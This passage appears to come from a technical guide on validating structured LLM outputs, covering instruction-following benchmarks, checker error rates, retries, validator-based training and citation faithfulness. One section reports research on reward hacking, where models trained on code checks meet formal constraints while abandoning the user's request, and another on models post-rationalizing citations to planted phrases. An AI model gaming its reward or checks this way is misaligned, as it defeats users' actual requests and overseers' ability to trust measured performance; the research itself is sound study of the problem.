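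The benchmark reports results per instruction and per prompt. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. Developers usually care more about the per-prompt figure, since an output that meets two of three requirements is often unusable.

IFEval also has a strict and a loose score. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last five words in bold. A plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. The loose score therefore also checks versions of the response with such markup, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") or the last line removed, in every combination. The response passes if any of the eight versions does, including the unchanged one, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one. GPT-4's score per prompt was 76.9%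 strict and 79.3% loose.

The loose score can also accept responses that break the instruction. With a 400-word limit, a 405-word response passes if its first line has at least five words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval is now too easy to tell good models apart. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed a top score of 95.0%, achieved by Qwen3.5-27B. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) observed that even models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 instruction types and that the skill didn't carry over to other types.

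The IFBench benchmark has 58 new constraints, each with a Python function that checks it. One requires the model's answer to contain two statements for every question. Others involve copying part of the prompt or controlling how individual words are used. The 300 prompts come from real, previously unpublished conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. In some tests, the constraint comes in a later message that asks the model to rewrite its earlier answer.

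Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on the new benchmark. Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap between these scores and those on IFEval as evidence that models overfit to IFEval. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so part of it reflects difficulty.

Scores have since risen a lot. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis runs 294 questions five times each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The 0.4-point lead is therefore about one question, which is too small to treat as a real difference.

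A model's general ability doesn't closely predict how well it follows such constraints. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, reported IFBench scores of 75.9% for GPT-5.5, 77% to 78% for several Gemini models, and 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models. One of those three, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index. Ai2 presented this gap as a sign that IFBench was still informative. About a month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough.

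The top score has barely moved since May, when it was 82.9%. The remaining failures may come from constraints that are hard to meet or from checks that reject acceptable answers, but the scores alone don't show which.

### Formats that businesses use

*FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2025, on 2,470 tasks closer to business use than, for example, writing a text with twice as many statements as questions. Code checks whether the model used whichever output format the task required, collected 10 to 15 pieces of customer information in the right order, or returned the top rows of a sorted table exactly.

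The format tests give clearer evidence that familiarity affects compliance than the comparison between IFEval and IFBench does. GPT-4.1 always succeeded when it had to write its answer as `\boxed{A}`, a notation common in maths training data, but only 53% of the time when it had to write `\boxed[A]`. Qwen3 235B Instruct's success rate fell from 100% to 73%. Square brackets are no harder to write than braces, so the likely cause is the models' greater familiarity with braces. A program that expects square brackets would reject `\boxed{A}` even if A were the correct answer.

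GPT-4.1 had the best overall format score, at 86.9%, but got only 32.5% of the sorting tasks right. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% on sorting when it could reason first and 16.0% when it couldn't. A validator can easily check whether a table is sorted, but if the model gets it wrong two thirds of the time, it makes more sense to sort the table in code.

Another category tests whether models decline to answer when they should, which the null option in the bridge record is meant to allow. Each model answers hard questions once normally and once with permission to skip. It passes if it skips a question it got wrong when answering normally, or doesn't skip one it got right. About 70 further questions have no answer in the supplied document, so the model must decline them. Scores in this category ranged from 32.8% to 86.0%.

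DeepSeek V3.1 came first overall with 74.0%, but its six category scores average 77.3%, so the published total needs some caution. The scores for including required content and avoiding forbidden content are also less reliable than the others, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge both and it was one of the models they tested. GPT-4.1 finished first in one of these categories and tied for first in the other.

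### When the checker is wrong

A false rejection occurs when a check rejects an output that meets the requirement, and a false acceptance when it accepts one that doesn't. The `months_between` function can cause a false rejection. It returns 0 for a bridge that closed on 31 January and reopened on 28 February, so the check can reject "one month", the answer most people would give.

False acceptance often happens because the code measures only part of what the user wanted. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The code only counts the words, so any name passes. If the task were to write an essay without commas, a single word would pass a check for commas. As a safeguard, *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, gives a response zero if it is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, no matter how many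 explicit instructions it follows. Such safeguards matter even more when developers train a model to pass the checks, because training can reward it for exploiting gaps in them.

Lee and colleagues measured both kinds of error on competition maths problems. Their code extracted each model's final answer and compared it with the reference answer, using software that recognizes equivalent algebraic expressions. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-nano, then graded the same responses. The table gives the error rates calculated from their counts, assuming the judge's verdicts are correct.

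| Format | Correct answers that code rejected | Wrong answers that code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 164 of 4,150 (4.0%) | 6 of 820 (0.7%) |
| JSON | 220 of 3,920 (5.6%) | 5 of 1,061 (0.5%) |
| XML | 242 of 3,955 (6.1%) | 6 of 1,018 (0.6%) |
| LaTeX | 288 of 3,960 (7.3%) | 4 of 1,016 (0.4%) |
| Markdown | 522 of 4,087 (12.8%) | 6 of 878 (0.7%) |

The code rejected "10%" when the reference answer was 10, "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when it was "3,5,7", and 864 when it was 864 square inches. False acceptances were rare. In one, the response mentioned the right answer, −2, but ended with the wrong one, 1, and the code apparently picked up the earlier number.

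Because the error rates differ by format, they also distort comparisons between formats. Markdown answers were 8.4 points less accurate than free-text answers when scored by code, but only 1.2 points less accurate when scored by the judge. For JSON, the difference shrank less, from 5.9 points to 4.8. Across the whole maths test, switching to the judge reduced the average measured accuracy loss from formatting from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the checker. The researchers could have written a separate extraction program for each format, but some would probably have been more lenient than others, which would also have distorted the comparison. The judge can make mistakes too, but it applied the same instructions to every format.

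As a model improves, a larger share of the validator's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a model returns 1,000 records, 980 of them correct, and the validator wrongly rejects 5.6% of correct records, as the code did for JSON. The validator would reject about 55 correct records and nearly all of the 20 wrong ones, so almost three quarters of the rejected records would be correct. If the developer's program automatically retries each rejected record, most retries would be unnecessary, and some could replace a correct record with a wrong one.

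Developers can estimate these rates by checking samples of accepted and rejected records by hand. A sample of only rejected records can reveal rules that are too strict, but not wrong answers that pass.

### Valid records with wrong values

If someone treats the schema check as a test of correctness, a record that is valid but wrong becomes a false acceptance. The Structured Output Benchmark by Singh and colleagues covers document images and meetings as well as the written texts discussed in the first section. Across all its tasks, each of the 21 models passed the schema check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

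| Source of the questions | Records | Passed the schema check, worst to best model | Values correct, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written texts | 5,000 | 85.8% to 99.97% | 83.0% |
| Document images | 209 | 74.6% to 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | 115 | 53.9% to 99.1% | 23.7% |

The models received all this material as text, including transcripts of the images and meetings, so the results don't measure how well they process images or audio. Written texts make up about 93% of the weight in the combined scores.

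The two measures aren't independent, because a record that fails the schema check gets zero for all its values, even correct ones. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest combined scores, passing the schema check 84.5% of the time and getting 66.7% of the values right. Many of its failures were simple syntax errors, and 659 of its 5,000 outputs on written texts didn't parse. Dividing 66.7 by 84.5 suggests that about 79% of the values in its valid records were correct. For GLM-4.7, which had the best value score at 80.4%, the same calculation gives about 83%. The models therefore differ much less at finding values than their value scores suggest.

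The strict scoring probably makes the poor result for meetings look worse than it is. An exact match is difficult when a field describes what someone said in a long discussion, and one extra item at the start of a list usually makes every later item count as wrong. The best model reached only 46.4% on the partial-credit measure, which also depends on position.

Singh and colleagues reviewed samples of the reference answers for written texts and estimated that about 3% of the records still contained errors. None of this fully explains the gap on written texts, where the median model passed the schema check 97.5% of the time.

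## Retrying, repairing and training against a validator

When a validator rejects a record, the developer's program can ask the model again with the same prompt, add the error message and ask again, fix the record in code, or report a failure. Developers can also use the validator's results in training so that the model writes fewer bad records. Retries, repairs and training all raise the share of outputs that pass, but they raise the share of correct outputs only as far as the validator's checks separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

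### When code can repair a record

Code can safely repair a record when the output can be read only one way, for example by removing a code fence around valid JSON. If the output is ambiguous, the repair can change its meaning.

| Rejected output | Possible repair | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `"answer_months": "3 to 5"` | keep the first number | an uncertain answer becomes a definite one |
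| `"answer_months": 30`, with a maximum of 12 | lower it to 12 | the record gives a number that neither the model nor the documents gave |
| `"source_id": "D3"`, with two documents | change it to D2 | the record names a false source |
| An explanation that exceeds a length limit | cut off the end | a qualification at the end disappears |

In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026), models marked up the arguments in online discussions. Code fixed small faults in the output, such as invalid IDs, while incomplete JSON went back to the model once with an error report. The retries improved compliance but took extra time and tokens.

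A program should retry only a limited number of times before it explicitly reports failure or hands the task to a person. This limit protects accuracy as well as the budget. If the bridge schema had no null option and the documents didn't give the answer, the validator would reject every truthful output, and the loop would end only when the model made up a number.

### Why three attempts may not reach 99.2%

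If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.8 and three attempts, this gives 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or 99.2%.

The same 80% could come from a system in which 80% of requests always pass and 20% never do. Three attempts would then succeed 80% of the time, the same as one. Most real systems fall somewhere between this case and fully independent attempts. *UpSkill* (2026) approximates this by treating k attempts as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. With ρ = 0.5, three attempts count as 1.5, and the success rate is about 91%.

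Failures repeat when their cause, such as a formatting habit or a rule that the prompt doesn't mention, stays the same. At temperature 0, the model usually even produces the same tokens again. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared which inputs made different model-written programs fail. On average, 65.9% of pairs deviated significantly from independence, and programs written by the same model had strongly correlated failures.

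*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random samples, repeated the same prompt up to five times after an invalid output. In its category of real-world tasks, Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and averaged 4.28 attempts per valid sample. If attempts had failed independently at that rate, the average would have been about 3.2, so some prompts probably failed repeatedly. GPT-5.4 needed no retries in that category, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed them on 10.9% of calls for text and code, so a capable model can still make repeated formatting errors.

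### Measured results with error messages

Amit Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, sending each rejected output back to the model with the validation error and allowing up to three retries. Of the 2,896 requests, 704 failed on the first attempt and 679 of those succeeded on a retry, which raised the success rate from 75.7% to 99.1%. The other 25 failed all four attempts, compared with about 10 expected if every attempt had passed independently 75.7% of the time.

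Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 24 of those 25. It had put every first attempt in a code fence, but with the error message, 240 of its 475 second attempts passed, and by the fourth attempt 451 requests had a valid output. The error message very likely caused this improvement. The experiment had no retries without a message, but the model ran at temperature 0, so repeating the prompt unchanged would almost certainly have produced more fences.

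The other 24 requests failed because the fence hid a second error. One field in each was too long on every attempt, but the parser stopped at the fence, so the error message didn't report the length. By the time Haiku dropped the fence, it had only one or two attempts left. Across all models, 32% of the retry messages reported only a parsing error when the JSON inside the fence also broke the schema. Removing the fence before validating would have put the schema error in the first message. Verma recommends this but didn't test whether the requests would then have succeeded.

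The remaining failure came from GPT-4o-mini, on the one rule that wasn't in the original prompt. The error messages included the rule, but the model still broke it every time.

Retries can also use a lot of compute. Each question in this test needed three valid outputs in a row, so it took at least three attempts. Haiku averaged 9.36 attempts per completed question.

### Whether to show the model its failed attempt

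A retry prompt usually includes the failed output along with the error message. The error message gives the model information, but the failed output makes similar text more likely, as any text in a prompt does. Several experiments have tried to separate these two effects.

Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models 378 programming tasks, with up to eight retries per task. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 74.9% of the tasks when each retry started afresh. It solved 68.8% when it saw its failed program, whether with the test output or with only a notice that the program was wrong. After seeing a failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% after a fresh start. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program shrank as the models improved. At 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts solved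 82.0% and attempts with test output solved 81.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) ran a similar experiment with mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step. They gave each model four more attempts, under different prompts, at problems it had already failed. The table shows how many of these problems each model then solved.

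| What the new prompt contained | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem and an instruction | 45 | 34 |
| The error message | 41 | 30 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |

For Qwen, the right error message offset nearly all the harm done by the failed proof. Most of this improvement came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. That is close to a formatting mistake, since the compiler's error message can show exactly what is out of date. The message didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. Neither model did better with any kind of feedback than with a fresh start, even in longer runs of up to 64 attempts.

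The content of the message matters too. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models write plans for 50 small text-adventure games, with four attempts per game. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games when the message said only which command was invalid. Repeating the invalid command and its exact location raised this to 18, and adding a list of allowed commands raised it to 36. The same information in ordinary prose led to 35 wins, so the format made little difference. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight produced no extra wins with the bare message.

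For the bridge record, a useful message would therefore be "`source_id` is D3, but only D1 and D2 are allowed". This message also shows the model how to pass the check without rereading the documents. Likewise, if a message includes the fact that the dates give 3 months but the answer is 5, the model can change the dates instead of the answer.

These results suggest retrying from scratch first when failures look random, and sending an error message when the same violation recurs. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which enforced a JSON schema on models exploring search problems, first retried invalid queries silently and explained the error only if the model kept producing invalid ones. Silent retries worked better, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the explanation.

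### What selection by a validator does

A validator also changes the proportion of right to wrong answers by rejecting some of them. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the validator accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 63 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so about 78% of the accepted answers (63/81) are right.

If the program replaces every rejected answer with a fresh one, it accepts more answers, but the share stays the same.

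| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 63.0% | 18.0% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 75.0% | 21.4% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 77.2% | 22.1% | 77.8% |

Before the check, the odds of a right answer are 7 to 3. The check passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5, giving 3.5 to 1. Each new attempt starts again at 7 to 3 and goes through the same check, so it ends at the same odds. For 95% of the answers that pass to be right, the check would have to pass only about 11% of this model's wrong answers instead of 60%. A pure schema check often passes right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so it hardly changes the odds.

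The calculation treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose instead that the model gets 90% right on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. The average is still 70%, and 78% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are still right. But the rejected answers come mostly from the hard questions, so only about 72% of the answers accepted on the second attempt are right. A developer could reasonably mark a record for closer inspection if it needed a retry.

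Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of limit in programming tasks. They let models retry until a program passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find faulty programs that had passed the first. Weaker models produced more of these, and some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers subtracted points for each faulty program that passed the small set, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though they treated computation as free. If a faulty program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number for a weak model can be zero.

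### Training on the validator's verdict

Developers can also use a validator to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the validator scores each one. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the responses pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

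Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, trained models in this way on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Their prompts combined several constraints, such as a word limit with required keywords. Training an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives 28.9 to 45.9 for IFBench, but the first figure belongs to the finished Tülu 3 and the second matches a Qwen model in the results.) The gain on IFBench shows that the skill at least partly carries over to unfamiliar constraints.

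A validator's verdicts can also supply pairs of good and bad responses for preference training, which teaches the model to favor one response over another. The results seem to depend heavily on how developers choose the pairs. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on simple pairs of a passing and a failing response lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score from 26.5 to 24.8. When the researchers altered one constraint at a time and paired responses that met the original instruction with responses that met the altered one, the score rose to 34.9.

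### Combining code with an LLM judge

Code can't check constraints such as "use a friendly tone". In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore used code to check length, format and keywords, and an LLM judge to check style and content. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. They trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 on about 22,000 instructions, then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives the scores on three benchmarks. One of them, CFBench, covers a much wider range of constraints than IFEval.

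| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge, each for its own constraints | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for style and content, no other checks | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for length, format and keywords, no other checks | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The combination did best on IFEval and Multi-IF, and came within a point of the best on CFBench. Trained with code alone, the model scored lower on CFBench than it had before training, so it apparently got worse at whatever the reward didn't measure. Some of the weak result may have a simpler explanation, since the code-only reward left out all constraints on style or content, which made up about 78% of those in the training data.

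The judge also has to be good. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B, which reasons before answering, with a larger model that doesn't, the trained model's IFEval score dropped from 84.5 to 76.9. But QwQ was slow, taking about 80% of each training step's time. A judge with 7 billion parameters, trained on QwQ's verdicts, ran on one GPU instead of eight and still led to an IFEval score of 80.0.

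### How models exploit format checks

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It is easy with the bridge record, because a record with an empty explanation, a null answer and no citations satisfies the schema and every rule in the validator. A model trained only on the validator's result could learn to return that record for every question.

Pyatkin and colleagues saw something similar after their training. One prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight six sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the prices. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for general answer quality brought this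 back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then 30, compared with 44.6 without the extra reward.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave leading models the IFBench prompts with and without the added constraint, and had three LLM judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". IFBench gives this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

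Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only the result of the code check as the reward. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the loss.

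### A diagnosis from Bayes' rule

Yoon and colleagues explain the loss with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. The probability of a response, given both the request and the constraints, is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so a good response needs both terms of the numerator to be high. The first is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the code checks. The second is the probability of the response if the user had made only the request, which the reward leaves out. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" scores perfectly on the first term, but almost nobody would write it in reply to the request alone.

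The missing term is easy to estimate because the original model assigns a probability to every token. Yoon and colleagues use the average logarithm of these probabilities, ℓ, which is higher for likelier responses. Simply adding a bonus for likelihood failed because the model learned to write long, repetitive text, since repeated phrases are easy to predict.

Their remedy, CALIF, rewards a response only for being about as likely as a normal answer. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraints and another to the request alone. The likelihoods of these two responses, both measured against the request alone, become the lower limit ℓ₀ and the upper limit ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is

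```
v          if ℓ is below ℓ₀
v + 0.1    if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above 0
0          if ℓ is above ℓ₁, or if v is 0
```

A reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would still earn v but no bonus, and repetitive text would earn nothing. In the rare case that ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and responses above ℓ₁ still get zero. The table shows what each part contributes for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking.

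| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code's verdict only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verdict plus a simple likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and response quality slightly, to 4.59. The models trained with it also beat the original ones in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, which include requirements that code can't check. Models trained only on the results of the code checks beat the original ones in just 14.

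A more common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0, hardly better than no training. A reward from a strong LLM judge led to higher response quality than CALIF in both models tested, but it led to lower constraint satisfaction and required running a second model during training. The quality comparison favors the judge reward because the final evaluation used the same grading prompt.

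CALIF improves constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points instead of 17.95, losing more than half of the gain. Some of the lost gain was probably worthless, like the five numbers, but the zero reward above the upper limit can also deny reward to good responses that are more predictable than the reference. The method also assumes that the original model answers the request well. If that model tends to give a fluent wrong answer, a similar wrong answer will also be likely and can receive the bonus.

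The quality scores come from LLM judges that rate the response against the request alone, so they also penalize losses that no model could avoid. For example, a recipe that may not use any word twice will be worse however good the model is. The training experiments cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much quality larger models would lose under the same reward, or how much of that loss CALIF would prevent.

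## How models are made to cite sources

Each citation in the bridge record has a document label and a quote. Developers can get these from a model in several ways, which differ in how much of the citation the model has to produce.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | nothing | the source may not exist |
| Markers requested in the prompt | nothing | a marker may match no document, or the wrong one |
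| Labels restricted to a list | the label belongs to a supplied document | it may be the wrong document |
| Verbatim quotes with a quote search | every accepted quote occurs in its document | the passage may be irrelevant |
| Positions in a stored document | the quote is genuine | the passage may be irrelevant, or the citation missing |
| Sources attached afterwards | the source exists, if the search covers real documents | the source played no part in writing the answer |

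A model given no documents can only write references from memory. Early versions of ChatGPT often produced broken links and made-up titles, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

The simplest way to get citations from such a system is to number the passages and ask for markers such as [1] after each sentence. A model can still write [7] when there are only five passages. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to models treating markers as placeholders with no link to a particular text. In its design, a small classifier decides when a citation is due. The software then compares the model's internal state with a summary vector of each supplied document and picks the closest match. The marker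 therefore always refers to a supplied document, which an enum also ensures in a JSON record.

### Copying the quote from stored text

Anthropic's citation feature takes the copying of quotes away from the model. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the API splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. The model writes its citations in an internal format, which the API turns into a document number, a position and the cited text. For the bridge record, the result would look like this:

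```json
{
  "type": "char_location",
  "cited_text": "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998 and reopened on 3 June 1998.",
  "document_index": 0,
  "document_title": "D1",
  "start_char_index": 0,
  "end_char_index": 68
}
```

Counting starts at zero, so D1 is document 0, and its only sentence takes up characters 0 to 67. The software copies `cited_text` from the stored document. The altered quote from the first section, in which the bridge "reopened three months later", can't occur because no stored sentence contains those words. But the model still chooses which sentence to cite, and it can choose the wrong one. If it points to characters 0 to 47 of document 1, the software will copy "The Birch bridge closed for five months in 1998."

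A genuine quote can also be hard to interpret on its own. If D1 had a separate sentence reading "It reopened on 3 June 1998", the quote wouldn't name the bridge. Developers can avoid this by dividing the document into larger blocks themselves. They can also give each document a title and background notes, which the model can read but not cite, so if the bridge's name appeared only in the title, no citation could show where it came from. For PDFs, citations give the position only as a page range, and the model can't cite scans without extractable text.

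The feature is hard to combine with a strict schema. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its API rejected requests that used both, because citations have to appear between pieces of text, which a strict JSON format doesn't allow. Anthropic no longer mentions this error in its documentation and recommends asking for one line per field, such as `answer_months: 3`, with a citation on each line. The developer's code then builds the record from the lines. Anthropic warns that prompting for only JSON may produce few or no citations, and that even the line format doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for every field. A developer who switches to this method gets genuine quotes but loses the enforced format, so the validator has more to check.

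Amazon's Bedrock platform has a similar interface. AWS's *CitationLocation* lists positions by character, chunk, page, search result or web address.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers often measure citation support with ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE calculates two scores using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another.

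Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages together fully support. A sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages together do. If a sentence scores zero for recall, all its citations score zero for precision.

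Suppose a model writes four sentences about the bridges:

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998. | D1 | 1 | D1: 1 |
| The Alder bridge reopened on 3 June 1998. | D1, D2 | 1 | D1: 1, D2: 0 |
| The Alder bridge was closed for less time than the Birch bridge. | D1, D2 | 1 | D1: 1, D2: 1 |
| The Birch bridge closed for five months in 1998. | D1 | 0 | D1: 0 |

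Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The third sentence is supported only by its two documents together, so both citations count. The fourth sentence is true but cites the wrong document.

Neither score measures whether the answer is useful. A program that returns the first passage it finds and cites it gets almost perfect scores, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. The two citation scores also don't measure whether a better source was available. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate requirement, which matters when documents contradict each other. If one report gave an outdated reopening date, a sentence that repeated the date and cited that report would have full citation support.

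The NLI model's decisions matched those of human judges 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision. Its mistakes matter more when developers use it to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to the NLI model. The automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human judges rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, apparently because the NLI model had scored some of the chosen answers too high.

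### Scores from 2023 to 2026

ALCE has three sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 contains "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists. The table gives citation recall followed by precision, in percent. The first three rows are from Gao and colleagues, and the last two are from Yu and colleagues.

| Model and method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
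|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, markers requested (2023) | 73.6 / 72.5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 20.5 / 20.9 |
| GPT-4, markers requested (2023) | 68.5 / 75.6 | 44.0 / 50.1 | 25.9 / 27.0 |
| ChatGPT from memory, sources attached afterwards (2023) | 26.7 / 26.7 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, markers requested (2026) | 55.9 / 60.0 | 35.5 / 33.2 | 16.9 / 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained with C2-Cite++ (2026) | 74.4 / 76.3 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 26.9 / 32.8 |

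Training brought Llama-3-8B, a small open model, up to about the level of ChatGPT in 2023. Its answers also became more correct on ASQA and ELI5, but less correct on QAMPARI, where the score fell from 18.6 to 13.8. Llama-3-8B is far weaker than today's leading models, so the last two rows show what the method adds, not how well the best systems cite.

In the third row, the model answers from memory and a search program then finds the most similar passage for each sentence. On ASQA, these answers were nearly as correct as those written from documents, but the program often found no passage that supported them. Attaching sources afterwards works much better if the model wrote its answer from the documents. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), researchers removed the citations from answers by Llama-3.1-70B and had an adapted 8-billion-parameter Granite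 model add new ones. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, while precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%.

### A supporting source that the model didn't use

All these scores measure citation support, not citation faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model already knows the answer and then looks for a document that agrees. Citations that a separate program attaches afterwards are unfaithful by design, because they had no influence on the answer.

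The researchers tested for post-rationalization with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support an answer without its context, so adding it should not change the citations of a model that cites documents for their meaning.

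Command R+ cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% when the model had marked the document as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Cohere's prompt template may have contributed to these rates, because it makes the model write an answer without citations first and then a version with them.

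The 57% means that the model often accepted planted words as a reason to cite, not that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and compared the results with what the model did when nothing was planted. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still there.

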